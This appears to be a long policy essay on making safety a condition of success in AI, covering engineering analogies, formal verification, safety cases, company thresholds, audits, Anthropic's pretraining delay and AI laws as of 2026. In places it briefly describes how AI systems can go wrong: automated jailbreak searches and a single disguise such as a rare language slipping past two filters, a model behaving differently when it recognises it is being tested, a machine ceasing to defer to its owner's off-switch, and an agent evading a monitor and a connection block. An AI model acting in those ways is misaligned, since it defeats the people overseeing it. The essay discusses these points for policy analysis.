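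Unlike a roof that has to bear snow, AI systems also face adversaries. People search language models for requests that get around the safeguards. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million. Someone who makes 1,000 ordinary requests has a 0.1% chance of getting one, but an attacker whose program tries a million has a 63% chance. If the attacker then publishes the wording that worked, everyone else can succeed at the first attempt. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, OpenAI had people evaluate ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

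Attackers also weaken the usual argument for several barriers. If each of two filters misses one harmful request in 1,000, and they fail independently, together they miss only one in a million. But an attacker may find one disguise, such as a rare language, that gets past both filters every time.

People do set standards for products that others will attack. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, rates safes by how long they resist skilled attackers with specified tools. A safe rated TL-30 has resisted them for 30 minutes. AI developers could similarly report how many hours experts needed to defeat a model's safeguards. That figure would go out of date much faster than a safe's rating, because a new attack on a model can spread worldwide in a day.

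Third parties bear much of the harm from AI, but engineering was similar in this respect, since most people at risk from weak bridges and boilers hadn't bought them. Russell compared the fossil fuel industry to a machine that pursues profit and ignores the damage it does to everyone else. Pinker preferred a simpler explanation, that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. Either way, harm to third parties is a reason to doubt that AI developers will adopt a safety criterion unprompted, and a reason for outsiders to impose one.

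AI in general does not resemble the other fields closely enough to support the argument, but a particular AI system can if someone specifies its purpose, where it will operate and the level of attack it must withstand.

### Can anyone state a safety criterion and test it?

Russell counts a machine as successful if its actions are likely to achieve people's objectives. To check this, an inspector would have to measure how closely the machine's ranking of possible futures matches people's own, and Russell told Pinker that nobody has a clue how to do that. Russell proposes machines that are uncertain about human preferences and are meant to behave well without such a measurement.

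An inspector could test something narrower, such as whether the machine lets people switch it off. But in the off-switch calculation, the robot waits for a person's decision only because it is unsure what she wants. A machine that passed this test in the laboratory might stop deferring to its owner after a year at home, if by then it had become certain, rightly or wrongly, of what she wants.

Russell's example of the faulty Pentium chip shows how little testing can cover. Two 64-bit numbers can take about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations of values, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need about 10²² years to finish. Russell pointed out that formal verification would have found the fault. Engineers using this method prove mathematically that a circuit or program meets a precise specification, so one proof covers every input. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial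 Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers verified this way.

Such a proof concerns what happens inside the computer, whose rules the engineers know. An AI system, however, acts in surroundings its designers only partly know. Russell said control engineers try to prove things about a machine and its surroundings together, but succeed only in fairly simple cases.

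Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Russell, want to extend such proofs to AI. They call their approach guaranteed safe AI, and it has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof, or a reliable upper bound on the risk, that others can also check. The guarantee can take the form

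P(S is violated | A, W) ≤ c

where A is the AI system, W is the world model, S is the specification and c is the highest acceptable risk.

For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how insulin, food and exercise change a patient's blood sugar, and how much this varies between patients. The specification might be that blood sugar never falls dangerously low, with c set at 1 in 100,000 a year. Safety would be a strict condition of success, because nobody would use the pump if its developers couldn't produce a valid proof, however well it had done in trials.

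Dalrymple and colleagues give several reasons for wanting more than tests. Relying on a test means assuming that the system will meet similar situations in use, but drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A clean record is also weaker evidence than people tend to think, as with Waymo's death rate. The paper suggests that a car that drives a million miles without needing help probably fails less than once in a million miles, but showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million such miles.

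Hansson's doubt about calculated risks applies to these guarantees too. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model of the patient is wrong in a way that matters, the guarantee shows only that the risk is below about 1 in 1,000. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a widely used software-testing tool objected that the proposal only moves the problem, because developers still have to show that the world model is accurate. He added that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle.

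*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification on its software, but their proof did not cover the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

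The same essay argues that nobody could prove a new virus harmless without simulating a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes of a single very simple cell's life. A commenter replied that Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed something more modest, such as a DNA-making machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That seems much more feasible, but such a machine may still make a dangerous virus that is not among them.

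Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is safe, and generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human ability.

A variation on Alan Turing's argument about computer programs shows roughly why. It uses a program that asks the AI system whether the program itself will ever stop. If the system answers yes, the program runs forever. If it answers no or declines to answer, the program stops. Both yes and no would be false, so a safe system has to decline. A person who trusts the system can work this out and so knows that the program will stop, which the system could not say. The result depends on the words "never" and "always". Bridge engineers accept a small probability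 of collapse, and the proof would not apply to an AI standard that likewise allowed rare errors.

According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), researchers cannot yet use formal methods to give strong assurances about how the most capable AI systems will behave. Since 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a programme based on guaranteed safe AI, first directed by Dalrymple. The agency hoped to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that people should use powerful AI systems only through a "gatekeeper" that checks them.

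Dalrymple changed the programme's course in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that general AI systems had improved so fast that it made more sense to build better tools for them than to train specialised systems. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million into tools that help AI agents write software and prove it correct, which it is trying first in cybersecurity. Although neither reason was a failure of the mathematics, the programme now concentrates more on proving things about what AI systems produce, and software with a clear specification is much easier to verify than a language model.

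### Models and the systems around them

Some critics think researchers who look for a safe model are testing the wrong thing. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used phishing emails as an example. A fraudulent email that asks an employee to open a document or a link may contain the same words as an honest one. The harm comes from the document or the linked web page, which isn't shown to the model that writes the email. A company can therefore protect its staff better with email filters and safer browsers than by relying on the model to refuse.

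Raji and Dobbe reach a similar conclusion from accidents. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her correctly. The safety driver was looking at her phone, and managers rarely checked the recordings of their drivers. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and traced the company's failures to an inadequate safety culture. Either a better vision model or a manager checking the recordings might have prevented this death.

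Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) generalise the point in *Unsafe at any AUC*, arguing that accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. Their title adapts Nader's, and AUC is a common measure of how well a model classifies things. One American healthcare model, for example, used patients' past costs to estimate how sick they were. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had been worried about bias, but the measure they chose hid it.

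Testing models is still useful. Engineers test steel in a laboratory without claiming that the result makes a bridge safe, and Kroll and colleagues accept that good components are necessary. Some dangers also come with the model, whatever system it is used in. In the incidents that Anthropic reported, some models were much harder to stop than others.

A safety criterion for AI is therefore possible, but only for recognised dangers in a specific system and use. The insulin pump could have one now. Nobody can yet state and test a criterion that would show that a general-purpose model is safe in all its uses.

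### The case for a separate safety field

If everyone who builds AI is responsible for its safety, developers might decide they no longer need specialists whose only job is to look for danger. Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed twice and killed 346 people, shows what can go wrong when a maker does much of its own checking. Kroll and colleagues describe how business pressure led the company to suppress safety work on the plane's new flight-control system. Boeing argued to regulators that the system had already performed well in a military tanker, but it worked differently in the 737 MAX, and pilots weren't told how.

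People under pressure can also change the test. When Silicon Valley Bank's risk model showed that a rise in interest rates could badly hurt the bank, the bank changed the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, losses from higher rates set off the run that destroyed it. Theodore Cooper had similarly changed the stress limit for the Quebec Bridge.

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, keeps such decisions away from people with deadlines to meet. The Navy set it up after the *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. Leveson, who studied the programme, describes a separation of powers in which managers may choose only among designs that an independent technical authority has approved. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat in the half-century before SUBSAFE and has lost one since, the *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 without SUBSAFE certification. Kroll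 and colleagues report that the Navy had cut safety work from the *Scorpion*'s last overhaul to get it back to sea sooner, though the cause of the sinking is still disputed.

Independent critics are of little use if they have no power over the decision. Engineers at a NASA contractor warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather in 1986, but their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. Experiments on group decisions have found that appointing someone to argue the other side has little effect if everyone knows that person is only playing a role. Kroll and colleagues conclude that critics need access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over the decision. A separate safety team doesn't have that influence if its company releases the product regardless of what the team finds.

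Google combines a built-in condition with separate people to enforce it. Its site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, give each service an error budget. A service that is supposed to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it uses up the 43 minutes, its developers have to stop launching new features until it is reliable again. Senior managers can make an exception, but they have to account for it afterwards. Kroll and colleagues think this works because managers agree to the limit before they know which launch it will delay. They also note that outages hurt Google itself. Somebody outside the company may have to impose the limit when the harm is to outsiders.

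A separate field also supports research that no product team needs. In a merged field, researchers would tend to choose safety work that also improves the product. The study of safetywashing found that this already happens under the label of AI safety. For example, in 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a method of training models on people's preferences between answers, partly to make AI safer. The method later helped turn language models into popular chatbots. It did make the models less likely to give harmful answers, but a company that wanted a better product would have paid for the work anyway.

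Safety research can increase risk if it encourages developers to release a dangerous system sooner. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which this happens. Like Peltzman's argument about drivers, the model shows that the effect is possible, but not how large it is.

Kroll and colleagues point out that nobody talks about "responsible civil engineering" or "trustworthy medicine". Russell's bridge remark is similar, but Kroll and colleagues' explanation is that those fields have rules and institutions that make safety measures enforceable. People hold up both fields as models of built-in safety, but a public official can still refuse the result. Since both fields build safety in and also check it separately, the premise that one does more good than the other has little support.

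### Is AI safety a branch of safety engineering?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) prefer to define AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whatever its methods. They argue against defining it as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards, estimates the risks and reduces them. One might expect AI safety to become such a branch if developers adopted engineers' habits.

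They first argue that an engineering definition would exclude central work. Philosophers ask whether almost any intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power, and legal scholars design licensing rules for large AI models. Neither group uses engineering methods, but both try to prevent harm. The broader definition explains what both groups have in common with someone who tests a model's resistance to attack.

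The second argument is practical. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine one research community that ranks projects only by how much harm they are expected to prevent, and another that also requires engineering methods. The second community would turn down some projects that would have done more good, and governments would hear from a narrower range of experts. Developers could also claim to take safety seriously while ignoring research that falls outside engineering. They are particularly concerned about harm from AI agents that act on their own, which they think has no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

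They reject a definition limited to future catastrophes for similar reasons. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained them, so it makes little sense to assign the two problems to different fields. They recommend that AI companies stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

The practical argument assumes that people can tell which projects will prevent the most harm, but they often can't. Any restriction on methods would do damage if they could, but when they can't, a shared method helps them recognise bad work. An engineer can find the error in another engineer's risk calculation more easily than two philosophers can settle whether machines will seek power. This is a reason to hold engineering work to engineering standards, but it doesn't justify excluding other kinds of work.

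Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue about the boundary of a field, and their view is compatible with building safety into every AI product. But it shows that a purely engineering approach would leave some questions unaddressed. Engineers can check whether an insulin pump meets a limit of 1 in 100,000, but their methods can't settle who should choose the limit or whether a machine may change the preferences it is supposed to serve.

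The argument for building safety into AI systems therefore supports a narrower conclusion than intended. Developers should treat a system as a failure if it doesn't meet a safety limit for its stated use, provided that somebody knows how to check the limit and is independent enough to refuse approval. For general-purpose models, many of those checks don't exist yet. Researchers in a separate safety field are still the most likely to develop them, because a product team has little reason to look for a danger that its customers will never notice.

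## Research norms that would make safety a condition of success in AI

Better safety checks will change little unless someone can require developers to pass them. A conference can refuse a paper, a laboratory can stop its own project, and a government can keep a model off the market. A rule about release applies to a finished product, so the researchers who built it may keep judging their work by benchmark scores. A conference can change what researchers count as a result, but it has no power over a company that doesn't publish.

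### Papers and conferences

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to describe the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. The organisers told reviewers to judge papers on technical merit and to pass serious ethical concerns to a separate panel. The impact statement therefore did not count in ordinary decisions, and the organisers rejected only four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds.

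Most authors wrote a short paragraph. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 broader impact statements and found that some were much more specific than others. Some authors wrote that their work was too theoretical to have foreseeable consequences. Ashurst and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that such a requirement needs clearer guidance and better incentives. Authors gained nothing by describing a danger frankly, and might have attracted the panel's attention.

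NeurIPS replaced its broader impact statement with a checklist in 2021. Authors must state, among other things, whether their paper discusses harmful effects and describes safeguards for any model that people could easily misuse. The organisers now reject papers without a checklist, but authors may answer "no" if they explain why, so safeguards are not a condition of acceptance.

Publication rules have worked better when reviewers could easily check compliance. In 2019 NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist and encouraged authors to release their code. Pineau and colleagues reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half to nearly three-quarters in a year, though releasing code was already becoming more common. In 2004 leading medical journals announced that they would refuse to publish clinical trials that researchers had not entered in a public register.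 Between May and October 2005, as the deadline passed, the number of trials in the main American register rose from 13,153 to 22,714. Editors can check a trial's registration in a minute, but they have no comparable way to check how society will use an algorithm.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a code of research norms that concentrates on evidence reviewers can check. Navaie starts by observing that most AI researchers try to show what a system can do, whereas safety researchers have to show what it will not do, even when someone is trying to make it. A score of 99.9% is excellent for most purposes, but a safety researcher needs to know what happens in the other 0.1% of cases.

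Navaie's code has eight principles. For example, researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, report failures as well as successes, and keep a record of what they don't know. For any major safety claim, they would have to commission at least one independent team to try to refute it. Reviewers would score a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each principle.

In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten papers on alignment. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent test of its main claim. With such a small sample, the true share of papers with independent tests could be as high as 28%. Four papers reported worst-case results, but all four studied attacks or robustness, where worst-case behavior is the topic.

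He also reports an audit of eight papers in which the raters' agreement, measured by the statistic κ (kappa), was 0.79. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters used the three scores equally often, they would agree a third of the time by chance, and a κ of 0.79 would mean they agreed about 86% of the time. This is evidence that people can apply the scores consistently. Nobody has yet shown that papers with high scores are more often right.

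If conferences refused papers that scored badly, the code would create a real condition of success, but mainly for research that makes safety claims. A paper that reports only a better programming score makes no such claim, so conferences could accept it as before. The code could even make safety research harder to publish than capability research. To change the success criterion for everyone, conferences would have to extend the condition to capability results, for instance by accepting an agent's score only if it excludes successes in which the agent broke a safety rule. A conference that did this alone might lose papers to its rivals, a problem Navaie recognises in his own proposal.

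### Safety cases

Inside a company, the nearest equivalent to an engineer's calculation is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of offshore oil platforms in Britain have had to submit safety cases since the 1990s. The requirement followed the 1988 explosion of the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people.

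Suppose a company wants to let an AI agent write and run programs on its network. A very short safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of breaking into an outside system. |
| Argument | To break in, it would have to try, escape the notice of a monitor, and get through a block on outside connections. |
| Evidence | Records suggest at most ten attempts a year. Testers staged 300 attacks on the monitor and 300 on the block, and none succeeded. |
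| Remaining doubt | The agent may be better at this than the testers, and one trick might defeat both barriers. |

A barrier that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of stopping 300 attacks in a row, so the company can be fairly confident that each barrier fails less than 1% of the time. If the barriers fail independently, both fail in at most 1 attempt in 10,000, and with ten attempts a year the yearly risk is at most about 1 in 1,000. But if whatever defeats the monitor also defeats the block, the yearly risk could be nearly 1 in 10. A reviewer should therefore send the company back to test the barriers together.

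A safety case makes safety a condition of success if a reviewer can reject it and the company then has to change the system or abandon it. It is a weak test if everyone has already decided to go ahead. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Contractors and officials had completed a safety case for the type before one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had left about 40% of the hazards open. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She also found little careful research comparing safety cases with other methods.

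Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against relying on safety cases for the most capable AI systems. He writes for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. One of his objections is that deciding at deployment is too late, because somebody could steal a dangerous model, or the method for making it, before any release. A company that must justify each deployment might also avoid the tests most likely to reveal bad behaviour.

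His more serious objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. A strict reviewer would have to reject every such model. Westover expects that reviewers would instead come under pressure to accept weak arguments, and that companies would carry on as before, but with the reviewers' approval. The history of the Nimrod supports his prediction. His objection is much weaker for a narrow product such as an insulin pump, where engineers know what they would have to show.

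### Safety thresholds and whether companies kept to them

Several companies have promised to add safeguards when a model becomes capable enough to need them. They set a capability threshold, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. If k(x) is a model's capability and s(x) is the strength of its safeguards, the rule is

if k(x) ≥ k\*, require s(x) ≥ s\*

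This condition of success applies only above the threshold k\*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set such thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

Some companies acted on these policies. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction. But companies also loosened their policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped its central 2023 promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safety measures in advance. The company's leaders argued that stopping would help nobody if competitors continued.

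That argument may be correct, but a limit that changes with what competitors do is no longer a limit in the structural engineering sense, where a designer is not allowed to use a weaker beam just because a competitor does.

Anthropic later held models back anyway. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that it had paused the general release of its most capable new models because its filters against misuse were not good enough. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved monitoring. So the company did much of what a binding condition would have required, but it chose when to apply the condition and can choose when to lift it.

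### Outside audits

Auditors can check whether a company does what it promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts examine AI companies' security, decision-making and internal use of models, as well as the models themselves. It defines four levels of assurance. Today's best audits reach only the lowest, at which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second level requires more access to confidential information. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not feasible yet.

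Developers can also influence what outside assessors examine, when they examine it and what they publish. Brundage and colleagues therefore want other ways of paying auditors, a body that audits the auditors, and rules against shopping for a friendly auditor. They also want findings to expire when the system changes, which could happen within days.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters a great deal how auditors are chosen, paid and checked. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly chose some factories for a system in which the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These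 auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. However, the regulator could already punish polluters, so better information had consequences. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the safety of an AI system.

Johnson reports that outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside Anthropic, with access to its models much like an employee's. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, used internal data and interviews to estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders could hardly have made this estimate from published results.

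But the evaluators can't stop a release. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of METR's role to that of banking regulators, because banks listen to regulators backed by serious government penalties. On 29 September the leading companies signed an accord at the White House that recommends similar evaluators across the industry, but it too is voluntary.

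### Amodei's delay and his proposals for a slowdown

No AI company wants to slow down alone, and in July 2026 employees of the leading companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatories. They fear that AI systems will soon do much of the research that produces better AI systems, and that capabilities will then grow faster than people's ability to control them.

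In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposes laws to slow AI development and describes what Anthropic has done without such laws. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to projects such as alignment.

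This condition of success applies before a model exists, so it affects researchers much earlier than a rule about release would. Amodei said he would extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, but outsiders can't check a company's satisfaction the way they could check a number.

The delay will probably do little to slow AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates for the AI Futures Project that it sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimate doesn't measure the delay's main purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its models harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it slows nothing. But Amodei also called six weeks "very substantial" in a race between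 companies rarely more than a few months apart, and Lifland's figure is a good reason to doubt that the delay slows the race much. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although other news may have contributed.

Amodei's proposed laws would require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company. The government could block a release, or even training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

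He also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to help develop the next one. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days. A waiting period fits none of the four arrangements, since it applies equally to safe and dangerous models. It gives people time to look for problems but doesn't determine what happens if they find one.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods for new AI models would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the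 frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly little and compares Amodei to a driver who slows down slightly near a cliff in thick fog when he ought to stop. The delay estimates depend on a model of events that have never happened, so they are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting the number of days.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree most about what should trigger a slowdown. Amodei prefers to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, because this would give companies a reason to improve safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of its computing power that a company may use to make AI more capable, with auditors checking the figures. It estimates that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay the most rapid phase of progress by about a year.

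Amodei's rule makes safety a condition of success. Under the limit on computing power, a company would gain nothing by making a model safer, but an auditor can measure computing power today, and nobody can yet measure whether a very capable model is safe enough. If Westover is right about safety cases, the limit would work sooner and Amodei's rule would become the better one as the science improves, though a government could use both.

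OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, notes that they would require companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and that they refer to perplexity as a measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, so a model with an average loss of 0.69 has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments of text each time. A company might use perplexity to tell when it needs stronger safeguards, but not to tell whether the safeguards work. Downes thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits.

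David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to control. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs, but the plan would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. If audits and evaluators cost $30 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue at a company earning $30 billion, but half at one earning $60 million.

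This is a good argument against applying the rules to everyone. Amodei proposes them for frontier companies, so lawmakers could exempt small developers, as California largely has. An exemption is risky, though, because some small models are dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove the safeguards. The rules could still protect the public even if Anthropic benefits because its smaller rivals can't afford to comply, as it may well do. The 1914 boiler code made boilers safer even though American boiler manufacturers could afford it more easily than small workshops could.

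### Laws in force by December 2026

Congress has not passed any of this. VandeHei and Allen point out that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, his first on the subject. Democrats won the House in November, and Johnson reports that their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had promised to make AI regulation a priority. Existing rules come from the European Union, two American states and the US government's improvised use of other powers.

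| Rule | Main requirement | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | Yes |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report critical incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's | No |
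| US federal review, since June 2026 | Give the government early access to leading models, officially by choice | In practice, yes |

California's law imposes its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. A company must follow the framework it publishes, but it writes that framework itself and may weaken it if it publishes the change and its reasons.

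New York came closer to making safety a condition of release. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to replace this ban with duties close to California's. Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to be stricter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as adding that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Shavell's model also supports using regulation and liability together.

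The EU's AI Act goes further. Its strictest duties apply to general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The Act presumes that any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses these risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict or recall them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

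Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires developers to decide in advance what level of each serious risk is acceptable, allow a safety margin, and proceed only if the model meets the standard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

On paper, this is very close to a structural engineer's check, including the margin. But a committee sets the engineer's limit, whereas an AI developer proposes its own and the Commission has to judge whether it is strict enough. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it mainly constrains developers at release. After four months of enforcement, there is no good evidence yet on whether it has made models safer.

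The US government can review leading AI models before release, but it has no published standard for judging them. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for examining models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any intention to require licences. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Parekh (2026) says in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that they were off the market for twenty days and that the government then restricted OpenAI's models too. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

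Officials can therefore reject a product. But The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. AI researchers can't plan their experiments around a federal standard they haven't seen, whereas drug companies after 1962 knew what evidence the law required.
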